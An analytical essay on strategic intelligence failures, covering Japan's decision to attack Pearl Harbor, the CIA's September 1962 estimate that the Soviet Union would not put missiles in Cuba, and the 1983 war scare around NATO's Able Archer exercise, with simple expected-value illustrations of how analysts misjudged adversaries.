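Kahn, quoted by Record, blames American "racism and rationalism". Many Americans thought the Japanese incapable of a skilled modern attack, and some officials, including Stimson, at first suspected that Germany was behind the raid. Americans also assumed that a much weaker government would weigh its chances as they did, which was mirror imaging. Contempt may explain why they underrated the Japanese navy, but it does not explain why they thought Japan had little chance of winning a war, because a Japanese admiral had reached the same conclusion. Yamamoto,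 who had lived in the United States, wrote about two months before the attack that Japan "must not start a war with so little chance of success".

### How Tokyo reached its decision

On 26 July 1941, after Japan moved into southern Indochina, then a French colony, Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. Britain and the Netherlands did the same. Roosevelt wanted Japanese importers to need a licence for each purchase, so that he could tighten restrictions from time to time without stopping all trade. But Acheson and the other officials who controlled the licences refused every request. When Roosevelt learned in August that no oil was going to Japan, he let the refusals stand, for reasons that remain unclear.

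Japan imported about 90 per cent of its oil, 75 to 80 per cent of that from the United States. Its reserves would last 18 to 24 months in normal use, and less in a major campaign. Teiichi Suzuki, who directed national planning, told a conference in September that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July even under strict rationing. Japanese leaders also expected the naval balance to turn against them quickly. Their fleet had 70 per cent of the American fleet's tonnage in late 1941. They calculated, correctly, that under existing building programmes this would fall to 65 per cent in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944.

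The United States asked Japan to leave its alliance with Germany and Italy and to withdraw its troops from Indochina and China as conditions for restoring trade. Hull repeated the demand for withdrawal in his note of 26 November. Japanese leaders feared that they would have to give up Manchuria, Korea and Formosa next. Yoshimichi Hara, who spoke for the emperor at the conferences, said that giving in would mean losing "in one stroke" the gains of Japan's wars since the 1890s.

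These leaders settled policy at liaison conferences between the cabinet and the armed forces and brought the most important decisions to an imperial conference, where the emperor gave formal approval. Four imperial conferences led to the war.

| Imperial conference | What it settled | What Washington learned at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July 1941 | Occupy southern Indochina, prepare for war with Britain and the United States, postpone any attack on the Soviet Union | A summary without the preparations for war |
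| 6 September | Finish preparing for war by late October, and decide on it if talks looked hopeless by early October | New Japanese proposals, without the time limit |
| 5 November | Go to war in early December unless talks succeeded by the end of November | The deadline given to Nomura, but not what would follow it |
| 1 December | Go to war with the United States, Britain and the Netherlands | Orders to destroy codes, and a hint to Berlin that war might come soon |

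Each stage except the last was conditional, and the conditions could change. The time limit set on 6 September passed without a decision for war. Konoye resigned on 16 October, and his successor, General Hideki Tojo, had the whole question reviewed before the conference of 5 November. When the conference met on 1 December to make the formal decision, the carriers had already been at sea for five days, with orders to turn back if the talks succeeded. Record writes that the September conference approved the operational plan for Pearl Harbor, but the naval staff in Tokyo was still resisting the plan then and gave way only in October, after Yamamoto threatened to resign. Until then, even a perfectly placed spy could have reported only a proposal to attack Hawaii, not a decision. Other staged decisions share this difficulty.

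### Two valuations of peace

A simple example shows how Washington could be right about Japan's chances and wrong about its choice. Suppose that war gives Japan a 10 per cent chance of an outcome worth 100 to its leaders, and otherwise an outcome worth 0. The gamble is then worth:

0.10 × 100 + 0.90 × 0 = 10

Suppose Japan had a 10 per cent chance of victory, and its leaders valued victory at 100 and defeat at 0. Attacking would then be worth 10 to them, which makes it absurd if they valued peace at 50, as Washington supposed, but the better gamble if they valued peace on American terms at 5. The two governments could therefore agree on the odds and still disagree about what a sensible Japanese leader would do. Acheson and Hornbeck argued from Japan's chance of victory and took the value of peace for granted.

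The example also shows why it made sense to hurry. If the American building programme cut Japan's chance of success from 10 per cent to 4 per cent by 1943, the expected value of war would fall to 4, and Tokyo would have to accept the terms it was refusing in 1941. Leaders who expect this have a reason to fight while war is still worth more to them than accepting the terms.

The United States was wrong to focus on reducing Japan's chance of success. Roosevelt kept the fleet in Hawaii from the spring of 1940, against its commander's advice, and the army sent long-range bombers to the Philippines in 1941. In the example, these measures would have to push Japan's chance of success below 5 per cent to deter an attack. Yamamoto remarked that moving the fleet within striking distance of Japan had also put it within Japan's striking distance. Washington could have raised the value of peace by accepting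 Nomura's proposal to return to the position before July, with Japan out of southern Indochina and oil flowing again. Marshall and Stark favoured such a deal because it would buy time. Hull considered a temporary agreement in November but dropped it.

### Was the decision irrational?

The naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison called Japan's choice "a strategic imbecility", and the French political thinker Raymond Aron called it senseless. Wohlstetter thought the Japanese were unrealistic to suppose that the United States would accept losing its power in the Far East after a short struggle. Record disagrees that the decision was senseless. He concludes that Japanese pride and the threat of economic ruin dictated it, and that by the autumn of 1941 Japan's leaders saw war and submission as their only choices. He cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who found in the Japanese records "a prolonged,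 agonizing debate between two repugnant alternatives". Japan's leaders held 56 liaison conferences on the question between April and December.

His account is a good answer to the claim that the decision was mad. Japan's leaders knew how strong the United States was, and their own staff paper for the September conference described an American surrender as "well-nigh impossible". They hoped to seize a ring of islands, make each one hard to retake, and wait for the American public to tire of the war. They also hoped that Germany would defeat Britain. The plan was poor, but they had reasoned their way to it from stated premises.

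Pride explains Japan's decision better than economic ruin, because the conference of 2 July accepted the risk of war with the United States before the freeze on Japanese assets. Record acknowledges this sequence but points out that earlier American sanctions were already hurting Japan. The embargo influenced the timing of a war that Japan had already chosen to risk for the sake of an empire. Some writers claim that Roosevelt provoked the attack to get into the war in Europe. The historian Robert Butow writes in Prologue Magazine that archival research does not support this claim. Roosevelt's wish for only a partial embargo also counts against it.

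The critics are on firmer ground about the price of defeat. In the example a lost war was worth 0, only slightly worse than peace on American terms. If it is worth anything less than about minus 6, the attack becomes the worse choice:

0.10 × 100 + 0.90 × (−6) = 4.6

Tokyo's case for war therefore depended on the belief that defeat would be hardly worse than submission. In September, Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, argued that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or gave in. Yamamoto had predicted in 1940 that Tokyo would be "burnt to the ground three times". Record acknowledges that the conference records show Japan's leaders refusing to discuss openly what defeat would bring. The army, which supplied the prime minister, never seriously assessed the United States as an enemy and considered a war against it the navy's business.

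Japan's leaders also rejected a third course, attacking the British and Dutch colonies and leaving American territory alone, because they thought Britain and the United States inseparable. They were right about Roosevelt, who promised the British ambassador in early December that the United States would fight if Japan attacked those colonies. But they paid little attention to Congress, which alone could declare war. In August the House of Representatives had voted to extend conscription by a majority of one, and Roosevelt worried for months that Japan would avoid American targets and leave him unable to respond. His adviser Harry Hopkins later recalled Roosevelt's relief, despite the disaster, that Japan had attacked American territory.

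## Cuba, 1962: the estimate that the Soviet Union would not send missiles

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed western Cuba. The next day, analysts found a launch site for Soviet medium-range ballistic missiles in the photographs, near the town of San Cristóbal. The missiles had a range of about 1,100 nautical miles, enough to carry a nuclear warhead to Washington. On 19 September, the US intelligence agencies had judged such a deployment unlikely in a Special National Intelligence Estimate. The Soviet leadership had approved the deployment on 10 June, so there was already a firm decision to discover, unlike in the autumn of 1941, when Japan's leaders were still arguing over their plans.

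Fidel Castro's communist government defeated a CIA-trained force of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. In late July 1962 Soviet ships began arriving in Cuba in unprecedented numbers, and photographs from 29 August showed that they had brought SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles. *Mind-Sets and Missiles* (Absher, 2009) describes what followed as a junior analyst in Sherman Kent's estimating office saw it. On 4 September President John F. Kennedy said there was no evidence of offensive missiles in Cuba, and warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if that changed.

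### The five conclusions

In the first conclusion of SNIE 85-3-62, *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), CIA analysts judged that Moscow valued Cuba mainly for political reasons and was arming it to protect Castro from an American attempt to overthrow him. They also wrote that Soviet leaders "evidently recognize" that an offensive base might provoke US military intervention. None of the estimate's five conclusions includes evidence that Soviet leaders recognized this, although the rest of the argument depends on it.

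Conclusion B was that the new weapons were improving Cuba's air and coastal defences, and that Castro, feeling safer, would do more to stir up revolution in Latin America. In conclusion C the analysts wrote that the Soviet Union might be "tempted" to add light bombers, submarines and short-range missiles if it thought the United States would not react militarily. These were the right kinds of weapons, since the Soviet plan included 42 light bombers, a submarine base and short-range nuclear missiles, but Moscow had already decided to send them.

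The mistake is in Conclusion D. The analysts wrote that the Soviet Union could gain considerable military advantage from medium-range and intermediate-range ballistic missiles in Cuba, or from a submarine base, which they thought more likely. But they judged that either step would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and would show a far greater willingness to take risks than Moscow had shown so far. In Conclusion E, they predicted that many Latin American governments would fear a Soviet military presence but leave the United States to deal with it.

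*CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (Lehman, 1962), an internal review written a month after the missiles were discovered, reproduces the main passages from the body of the estimate. The analysts saw that missiles in Cuba could make up for the Soviet Union's small number of intercontinental ones, and that defying the United States so close to home might be worth a good deal to Moscow "if they could get away with it". But they thought Soviet leaders would almost certainly conclude that they could not, and noted that Moscow had not put such missiles even in its East European satellites. They advised examining the possibility carefully, but that advice does not appear in the five conclusions, the part a busy official was most likely to read.

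### What the files contained

Cuban refugees and agents had been reporting Soviet missiles for years. Lehman counted 211 such reports in the CIA's files from before January 1962, all of them false or mistaken. Between May and early October 1962, the government's photographic interpreters checked 138 reports about Cuba. Only three described missile activity that the anti-aircraft and coastal defence missiles could not explain, and the photographs contradicted all three. Missile reports were weak evidence because they were so common in quiet periods, so the analysts had good reason to doubt the next one.

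The CIA's inspector general later listed eight reports that could be related to offensive missiles, out of a thousand or more from the six months before 14 October. Kent wrote in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that two or at most three of the eight should have "stopped the clock", and that none of those had reached Washington by 19 September.

The most useful report came from a refugee who had seen a convoy in Havana on 12 September carrying long objects under canvas. He drew their outline and picked out the Soviet SS-4 medium-range missile from photographs. The CIA circulated his account on 21 September according to Lehman, or on the 27th according to Absher. Another observer saw a convoy heading towards San Cristóbal on 17 September, and his report arrived ten days later. Castro's personal pilot boasted on 9 September of mobile ramps for intermediate-range rockets, but the CIA did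 not circulate the remark until the 20th.

One possible exception is an agent's report of a guarded zone in Pinar del Río, the province containing San Cristóbal, where secret work "believed to be concerned with missiles" was under way. Absher says the CIA distributed this report on 18 September, the day before the estimate, but he also groups it with those that came too late to affect the estimate. Even if it did arrive in time, an analyst would have seen it alongside more than two hundred false reports.

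Lehman criticises the analysts more strongly for how they handled the evidence they did have. They compared the build-up with slow Soviet aid programmes for Egypt, Iraq and Indonesia, although this one was moving much faster and Soviet troops were probably manning the new sites. On 3 September Ray Cline, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, had already reported that crews were building the anti-aircraft sites "on a crash basis". The Soviet Union had also been less cautious elsewhere. In August, as Indonesia's dispute with the Netherlands over West New Guinea reached a crisis, Soviet crews had taken submarines on war patrols under nominal Indonesian command.

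Rostow, a senior State Department official, noticed the change of mood. On the day of Cline's report, he told Kennedy in *Memorandum From the Counselor of the Department of State* (1962) that Moscow seemed inclined "to double its bet rather than cut its losses", but he too thought the deliveries were defensive.

### Kent's defence

Kent did not deny that the estimate was wrong, but he argued that the analysts, lacking direct evidence, had looked for indirect signs and read them sensibly. The weapons arriving in Cuba were consistent with a plan to deter an American invasion. The Soviet Union had been careful in earlier Cold War crises, and its leaders must have known how furious Americans were about Castro. When the analysts asked whether Moscow would take so great a risk in Cuba "of all places", the pattern of Soviet foreign policy "shouted out its negative".

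According to Absher, just before the estimate went out, Kent told his whole staff that John McCone, the CIA's director, believed the missiles were coming, and asked each of them in turn for an opinion. Nobody agreed with McCone. Kent said the office needed a better reason to predict missiles than that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was a son of a bitch, since "the President knows he's a son of a bitch". Absher himself expected Moscow to build a submarine base first and watch the reaction.

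Kent disagreed with critics who thought the analysts should have warned of the worst the Soviet Union could do. He found this kind of estimate tempting, because nobody can accuse its writer of complacency, but he thought officials would either tire of the warnings and ignore the one that mattered, or become frightened and make a drastically wrong decision. He was equally scornful of estimates that only list everything a rival might do. He also doubted that a "red team" told to think like the Kremlin would have done better.

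His objection to worst-case estimates is sound, but it does not justify addressing a dangerous possibility with only a remark about Soviet practice. The analysts could have called the missiles unlikely and still told Kennedy what to look for and where. Even a one-in-twenty chance of nuclear missiles in Cuba was reason enough to keep photographing the island.

Kent's last and boldest argument was that analysts can predict a leader who is sane, well informed, mindful of his country's interests and obliged to consult others, but not when he does something so rash that it looks suicidal. He wrote that no process can foresee "a dramatically wrong decision". He also claimed some vindication, because the American reaction was as strong as the analysts had expected and Khrushchev had to withdraw the missiles.

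The crisis shows that the analysts correctly judged how the United States would react, but their task was to predict what the Soviet Union would do. Kent also omits the understanding that the United States would later withdraw its missiles from Turkey, which made Khrushchev's gamble look less like a pure blunder. If Kent is right, estimates fail just when governments most need them, since Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor were both dramatically wrong decisions.

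### What Khrushchev thought he could get away with

Khrushchev said the idea came to him on a visit to Bulgaria in May 1962. He meant to install the missiles secretly in September and October, then tell Kennedy about them after the American elections in November. By then they would be ready to fire. He expected Kennedy to accept them, as the Soviet Union had accepted American missiles in Turkey. The analysts had assumed the deployment would provoke Washington, and had not considered that Khrushchev might hope to finish it before Washington knew.

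In his memoirs, Khrushchev gave three motives: to protect Cuba from a second invasion, to even the nuclear balance, and to preserve Soviet prestige in Latin America. Absher ranks the nuclear balance first. The planned force of 24 medium-range and 16 intermediate-range missiles, not counting reserves, would have doubled the number of Soviet missiles able to reach the US mainland.

Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, follows the historian John Lewis Gaddis in ranking the defence of Cuba first among Khrushchev's motives. Smith says Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive, whereas Kent and Absher suggest he thought its resolve had weakened. Khrushchev may well have believed both, fearing an invasion of a poorly defended Cuba while doubting that Kennedy would go to war over missiles already in place. His fear had some basis, because the Kennedy administration was running a large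 covert campaign to remove Castro, although Khrushchev admitted he had no documentary proof of a planned invasion.

Smith, writing in the CIA's journal, accepts that the analysts asked the right question but faults them for never testing the assumption behind their answer, that Soviet leaders understood how strongly Americans felt about Castro. They imagined a Soviet leader who was, in Smith's words, "essentially a Russian-speaking Western rational actor". If they had written the assumption down, they might have qualified their forecast or prompted Washington to make its feelings plain to Moscow.

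This criticism is fair, but checking the assumption might not have changed the estimate. Some Soviet leaders understood how Americans would react. Foreign minister Andrei Gromyko told Khrushchev that missiles in Cuba would cause "a political explosion in the United States", and Anastas Mikoyan, the first deputy prime minister, doubted that the Americans would accept them or that the operation could stay secret. Khrushchev overruled both. A good source in the Soviet foreign ministry might therefore have made the analysts more confident in their mistaken estimate. The analysts also needed to know whether Khrushchev would listen to his advisers.

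Kent had argued that leaders are predictable partly because they need to consult others. He attributed the estimate's failure to the temporary victory of an "aberrant faction", but Absher reports that the Presidium, the top Soviet leadership, approved the plan unanimously. Kennedy's explicit warning on 4 September, after the operation had begun, did not deter Khrushchev, who authorised more nuclear weapons for Cuba three days later.

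### Why McCone guessed right

McCone first raised the possibility in August. He noticed that the SA-2 sites were not protecting airfields and concluded that they were meant to stop the U-2s from seeing ballistic missiles arrive. He was on honeymoon in France while the estimate was being written, and argued the point by cable.

According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the cables, McCone wrote on 10 September that such expensive Soviet defences in Cuba made little sense unless they were there to hide something. In the State Department's *Telegram 23209 to McCone, September 16* (1962), which he sent despite the title, he recalled watching crews install American missiles in Britain and Italy. He thought the Soviets could package a missile unit so that it would be ready within hours of clearing a site and pouring a modest concrete pad. On 20 September he objected to the finished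 estimate, arguing that a base in Cuba would give Moscow a strong bargaining position everywhere else and might therefore be worth an unexpected risk.

The Board of National Estimates, which Kent chaired, had already answered McCone in the State Department's *Telegram 75341 from McCone, September 11* (1962), another cable whose heading reverses sender and recipient. The board thought the SA-2s had a simpler explanation and that the danger of American intervention outweighed any gain from missiles. It added that Cuba was "leaking like sieve", and that a sudden crackdown on refugees and legal traffic would be a strong sign of a secret build-up. About two weeks later the Cuban government barred Western correspondents from leaving Havana without special permission. The CIA reported this to Kennedy on 27 September, but nobody revised the estimate.

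On the evidence available in early September, the board had the stronger argument about the SA-2s. Moscow had supplied such missiles to Egypt, Iraq and Indonesia, and an August estimate had allowed for their arrival in Cuba, so they could be expected whether or not ballistic missiles followed. McCone had also been premature when he told Kennedy on 10 August that he believed crews were already building launch sites, since the missile units had not yet left the Soviet Union. Smith cites a scholarly study that finds no general lesson in McCone's success.

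That verdict is too dismissive. McCone had only a hunch about Soviet intentions, but he saw that once the anti-aircraft missiles were working, a lack of photographs would prove nothing. He therefore asked for more flights while they were still possible.

### The gap in the photographs

On 10 September senior officials met at the White House to plan further U-2 flights. Two days earlier Chinese Nationalist forces had lost a U-2 over China, and the Soviet Union had just protested an American one over Sakhalin. Secretary of State Dean Rusk feared losing another over Cuba. The planners therefore replaced two long flights with four short ones, two of them outside Cuban airspace and all of them clear of known SA-2 sites. Lehman found no record that anyone at the meeting mentioned ballistic missiles. Bad weather then covered the target areas on 20 of the next 26 days.

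Absher counts 39 days without a flight over Cuba's interior, from 5 September to 14 October. Lehman lists brief overflights on 26 and 29 September, but they covered eastern Cuba, the Isle of Pines and the Bay of Pigs. Nobody photographed the San Cristóbal area between 29 August and 14 October, a gap of 46 days.

The gap delayed discovery by up to four weeks, but it did not cause the mistaken estimate. Lehman calculates that the first missile equipment could not have been visible at San Cristóbal before 17 September, so even daily flights would have given the analysts only two days' notice.

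The gap in U-2 flights also misled the analysts. Absher recalls that he and his colleagues assumed the U-2s had flown and found nothing. When Dino Brugioni, a photographic interpreter, told Kent that there had been no flights over the interior since 5 September, Kent replied that this was "another ball game" and none of their business. But the absence of an indicator is evidence only if someone could have seen it. Kent still overlooked this in 1964, when he wrote that September's photographs had repeatedly proved observers on the ground wrong.

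Few of the CIA's Cuba analysts were cleared to know about the U-2 programme, so they did not know that the flights were avoiding the places they had asked about. Officials had also forbidden intelligence publications to mention possible offensive weapons, for fear of leaks before the elections. Lehman thought that without this order Kennedy might have heard about San Cristóbal a little over a week earlier. McCone returned on 23 September and pressed for flights over western Cuba, and Kennedy approved one after a meeting on 9 October. Lehman found no sign that the estimate had discouraged flights, which suggests that it did less damage than the caution about flying the U-2.

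### The troops and warheads nobody counted

Soviet personnel travelled to Cuba posing as irrigation and agricultural specialists, and moved equipment from the ports at night. On 4 September the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, assured Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, that there would be no offensive weapons, and in October a Soviet go-between repeated the promise. Absher says nobody he knew in the estimating office believed the farming story. The air defence system was better cover because it was real and explained the convoys, the secrecy and the Soviet crews. As with the German story of a landing in Britain in 1941, true evidence made the false explanation more convincing. In late August analysts marked four farms near Sagua la Grande as suspected missile sites. They amended the record when the next photographs showed an SA-2 site nearby, but the Soviets later built ballistic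 missile sites in the same area.

The analysts also badly undercounted the force. On 18 September the CIA put the number of Soviet technicians in Cuba at about 4,200, including those on two ships still at sea. The Soviet plan called for 50,874 military personnel. The figures are not directly comparable because part of that force had yet to arrive, but the CIA still thought the Soviets were sending a training mission.

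Warheads were even harder to find. On 19 October American experts reported no evidence of a working nuclear storage site, though they advised assuming that warheads could be in Cuba. Refugees had reported short-range rockets, but the experts had no photographs of them. The Soviet plan included 80 nuclear cruise missiles for use against an invasion or the US base at Guantánamo, and in September Khrushchev added 12 warheads for short-range Luna rockets and six bombs for aircraft. He later withdrew tactical nuclear weapons from the island, so at least some had arrived.

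On 20 October US analysts advised in another estimate that a rapid occupation of Cuba was more likely than limited action to make the Soviets pause before opening new conflicts elsewhere. In July Khrushchev had given his commander in Cuba permission to use the tactical weapons against an invasion if he lost contact with Moscow. According to the Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov, Moscow withdrew that permission hours before Kennedy announced the discovery on 22 October. Absher believes that American forces were two or three days from attacking when Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles.

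## The war scare of 1983: what Moscow and Washington each misread

In 1981 the Soviet Union began a worldwide search for signs that the United States had decided to launch a surprise nuclear attack. The United States had made no such decision, and historians dispute how many people in Moscow believed it had. In November 1983 Soviet air units took unusual precautions around a NATO exercise called Able Archer 83. The following May, US intelligence agencies judged that Soviet leaders did not really fear an imminent war. The American analysts had a harder task than in 1962, because they had to estimate what Soviet leaders thought the United States intended.

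Relations between Moscow and Washington were bad throughout 1983. In March President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced a plan to defend the United States against missiles. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard after it strayed into Soviet airspace, and in late October American troops invaded Grenada. NATO was also about to deploy American Pershing II missiles in West Germany. *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) reproduces a memorandum in which a CIA official estimated that these missiles could hit Moscow in about ten minutes. The senior Soviet commanders had come of age during the Second World War and remembered the surprise German attack of 1941.

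### What the KGB looked for

RYAN, a search by the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, for signs of a nuclear missile attack, took its name from the Russian words for such an attack. Yuri Andropov, the KGB chairman when the search began, became the Soviet leader in November 1982. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, dates the first worldwide instructions to mid-1981. According to Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the intelligence chiefs of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance with Eastern Europe, discussed cooperation in May 1982, and some KGB posts abroad received a list of indicators only in February 1983.

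Andropov does not seem to have expected an attack at first. In July 1981 he told Erich Mielke, head of the Stasi, East Germany's security service, that the Americans were preparing for war but did not intend to start one. He thought Washington wanted enough military superiority to force the Soviet Union to give way.

The indicators fell into four groups, and Miles gives examples of each from an East German document of November 1984:

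| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Political and military | Unusually full car parks at the White House, several former presidents arriving in Washington, officials abruptly leaving dinners and balls, extra maintenance of nuclear missiles |
| Intelligence | More Western agents entering Warsaw Pact countries, Western embassies destroying documents in bulk |
| Civil defence | Spot checks on fallout shelters, major blood drives, museums closing to evacuate their collections |
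| Economic | Large transfers to banks in neutral countries, mass slaughter of livestock |

Some of these signs would be alarming, but a full car park at the White House could equally mean a budget dispute or trouble in Lebanon. The KGB needed to know how often the car park filled up in an ordinary month to learn anything from it. Anyone who draws up a similar list for a race to AGI will need the same sort of baseline.

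Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming when the list reached their office. They ignored the instructions until they realised that Moscow was serious. In the summer of 1983 they sent some reports that he later thought might have added to the hysteria. He wrote that KGB posts had to report alarming information even if they doubted it.

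An officer who must send alarming reports whether or not he believes them will send about as many in peacetime as before a war, so his reports are weak evidence that war is coming. But a reader in Moscow who did not know of his doubts would treat each one as a real warning. The board describes a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which anxious leaders demanded reports and the reports made them more anxious. In 1983 officers in London passed on signs of a threat that did not exist because their headquarters wanted to hear about it, much as Golikov had played down a real threat in 1941 because Stalin did not.

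### A computer that measured weakness

The KGB also wanted a computer to weigh the evidence. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) summarises a description of the model by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. Military and economic specialists built a database of 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, including the indicators that agents reported. The model compared the strength of the two sides and soon calculated that by 1984 Soviet power had fallen to 45 per cent of American power. According to the board, the model was meant to warn when the Soviet Union had become so weak that attacking first might be justified.

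This figure was an estimate of capability. It could show that the United States wanted a war only if one assumed that Washington would attack once it had a decisive advantage. Soviet officers may have found that assumption natural because their own doctrine stressed surprise and striking first. Their plans also used exercises to hide preparations for an offensive, as they had done before invading Czechoslovakia in 1968. If so, they were mirror imaging, a possibility the American analysts of 1984 recognised.

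Miles doubts that RYAN mattered in 1983. He found that the KGB housed it in a research institute and, until early 1985, called it a "problem" to solve rather than an operation. A month before Able Archer, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that the central decisions about it had not yet been made. Officials settled the final list of 292 indicators only in 1986. Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, thought the whole project was a waste of time.

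Miles is persuasive about the computer, and we should not assume that its output drove Soviet decisions during the exercise. But his evidence does not rule out that the instructions to KGB posts mattered. They were in force by February 1983 and did not depend on the computer. The final list of what to collect came late, but officers in London were already working from an earlier one.

### Able Archer 83

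NATO held Able Archer every year to rehearse the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise ran from 7 to 11 November, at the end of a longer series of manoeuvres called Autumn Forge. In its scenario, proxy wars in the Middle East drew in the superpowers, and Soviet forces invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway and then crossed into West Germany using chemical weapons. NATO responded with chemical weapons, then nuclear strikes on East European cities, and finally an all-out nuclear attack.

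Some features of the Able Archer exercise could have looked threatening. Jones and his co-authors list new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, a move between war headquarters, and simulated alerts that rose to the highest level. Some aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. During Autumn Forge, 170 flights under radio silence had brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe. But American officials kept Reagan, Vice President George H. W. Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise to make clear that it was only a rehearsal.

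The Soviet military reaction was the largest that Western intelligence had seen to such an exercise. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would deliver them. Other flights stopped from 4 to 10 November, and the board thought this was probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.

The fullest account of the alert is a 1989 memorandum by Leonard Perroots, who was intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe at the time of the alert. The State Department published it in 2021 in its official documentary history. According to intercepts by the US National Security Agency (NSA), Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert on the evening of 2 November. Each regiment was to arm one squadron and hold it at 30 minutes' readiness. If the order applied to every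 regiment, at least 108 aircraft were on alert. One squadron asked permission to leave off its jamming pods because of an unexpected weight and balance problem, and Perroots's analysts inferred that it was loading weapons it had never carried before.

Perroots told his commander, General Billy Minter, that the activity was unusual but did not justify raising the alert level of American aircraft. On 2 December, three weeks after the exercise, the NSA reported that the Soviet air army in Poland had also gone on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots wrote that he was uncertain what he would have advised if he had known this in November.

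American intelligence was also slow to notice that Soviet aircraft had stopped flying. The alert began on a Wednesday night. There was no flying on Thursday or Friday, a weekend followed, and Monday was the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution, so each quiet day had an innocent explanation. The warning system registered nothing until around 9 November, a week after the flying stopped, when a satellite photograph showed fully armed fighters at a base in East Germany. Perroots suggested moving the exercise away from the holiday in future.

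### The estimate of May 1984

Gordievsky's reports worried the British government, which raised the matter with Washington in March 1984. The State Department's intelligence bureau gave a sceptical briefing that its author intended "to discourage the British", and some American officials suspected London of trying to get Reagan to soften his language and delay the new missiles. The agencies nevertheless reviewed the evidence and on 18 May issued a Special National Intelligence Estimate, written mainly by Fritz Ermarth, the CIA's national intelligence officer for the Soviet Union.

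Ermarth and his colleagues wrote that they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict" with the United States. They judged that Moscow's talk of war was propaganda, meant to discredit American policy and encourage the peace movement in Western Europe. They thought each Soviet military measure could be explained on its own, and that the reaction to Able Archer was a counter-exercise, though somewhat larger than usual. Ermarth later said that the Soviets had been "just rattling their pots and pans".

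Their best argument was that a government expecting nuclear attack would prepare all its forces, and only selected air units had moved. That inference is sound if the Americans would have seen a wider alert. But they had taken a week to notice that the flying had stopped and about two more to learn how far the alert extended. The board also found that when analysts had no information about a unit, they assumed its readiness was unchanged. Kent had made a similar mistake in September 1962, when he took the lack of photographs to mean there were no missiles. Some intelligence officials later suggested to the board that Moscow had limited its preparations to avoid provoking the attack it feared.

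The analysts did record their doubts, noting that they had little information about the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, and had not closely examined how Moscow saw NATO's exercises. They also conceded that the shrill propaganda might reflect "a genuine Soviet worry", but, as in the Cuban estimate, this appeared deep in the text and not in the main judgments. The agencies then prepared a version for NATO allies that left out every reference to Able Archer.

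In June William Casey, the director of the CIA, sent Reagan a memorandum, based on his warning staff's work, describing a "rather stunning array of indicators". The Soviet army had not sent its trucks to help with the harvest, troop rotations were late, and tractor factories were making tanks. Casey observed that bluster normally takes few resources, whereas these measures took many. That was good evidence against pure propaganda but weaker evidence of fear, because a state preparing for a long military competition would commit some of the same resources. The next day Ermarth and a colleague drafted talking points in which Casey was to say he had not meant to suggest any immediate danger. In August the agencies repeated the May judgment in almost identical words.

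Senior officials in Washington found it hard to believe that the Soviets were afraid. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, doubted that they could really expect an American nuclear strike because he knew how preposterous the idea was. He was right about his own government, but Soviet leaders did not have his knowledge of its intentions.

### The verdict of 1990

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, reopened the question after Perroots sent it his memorandum as he retired in 1989. Its staff read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. In February 1990 the board concluded that Soviet leaders had genuinely feared a sudden American attack, that the 1984 estimates were overconfident, and that assessments given to the president had "understated the risks". It added that the United States might have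 placed relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger".

The board admitted that part of its confidence came from information nobody had in 1984, mainly what Gordievsky supplied after he defected in 1985. Its larger complaint was that the analysts had defended a single conclusion when they should have set out three possibilities: propaganda, a power struggle in which Kremlin factions exaggerated the threat, and real fear of an attack. They should also have estimated how likely each possibility was and how much harm would follow if the government wrongly rejected it.

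The second figure can matter more than the first. Suppose, purely for illustration, that analysts give real fear a probability of only 20 per cent, and that ignoring a real fear would do harm of 100, because an American alert might then set off a Soviet strike. Suppose too that taking a bluff for real fear would do harm of 5, in needless concessions:

Expected harm of ignoring the fear: 0.20 × 100 = 20

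Expected harm of taking it seriously: 0.80 × 5 = 4

Taking the fear seriously remains the better policy unless the probability that it is genuine falls below about 5 per cent. That threshold depends heavily on the two harms, which nobody can measure, and an adversary who learns that shows of fear win concessions will stage more of them. Kent's objection to worst-case estimates therefore still has some force. But many sensible precautions, such as changing the date of an exercise, concede almost nothing.

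Reagan had reasoned differently. According to McFarlane, he thought the Soviets were either paranoid, which Washington could not let bother it, or faking fear to intimidate Washington, which was even more reason to pay no attention. Both possibilities led him to the same policy because he did not see Soviet paranoia as especially dangerous.

### How close was war?

Jones argues that Moscow feared Able Archer might be a planned nuclear attack. He and his colleagues treat the board's review as the strongest evidence that the danger was real, because the board's staff had access to all the US intelligence files. The board had "little doubt" that the exercise genuinely worried the Soviets, but it was less certain elsewhere, writing that military leaders "may have been" seriously concerned and that the depth of their concern was hard to gauge.

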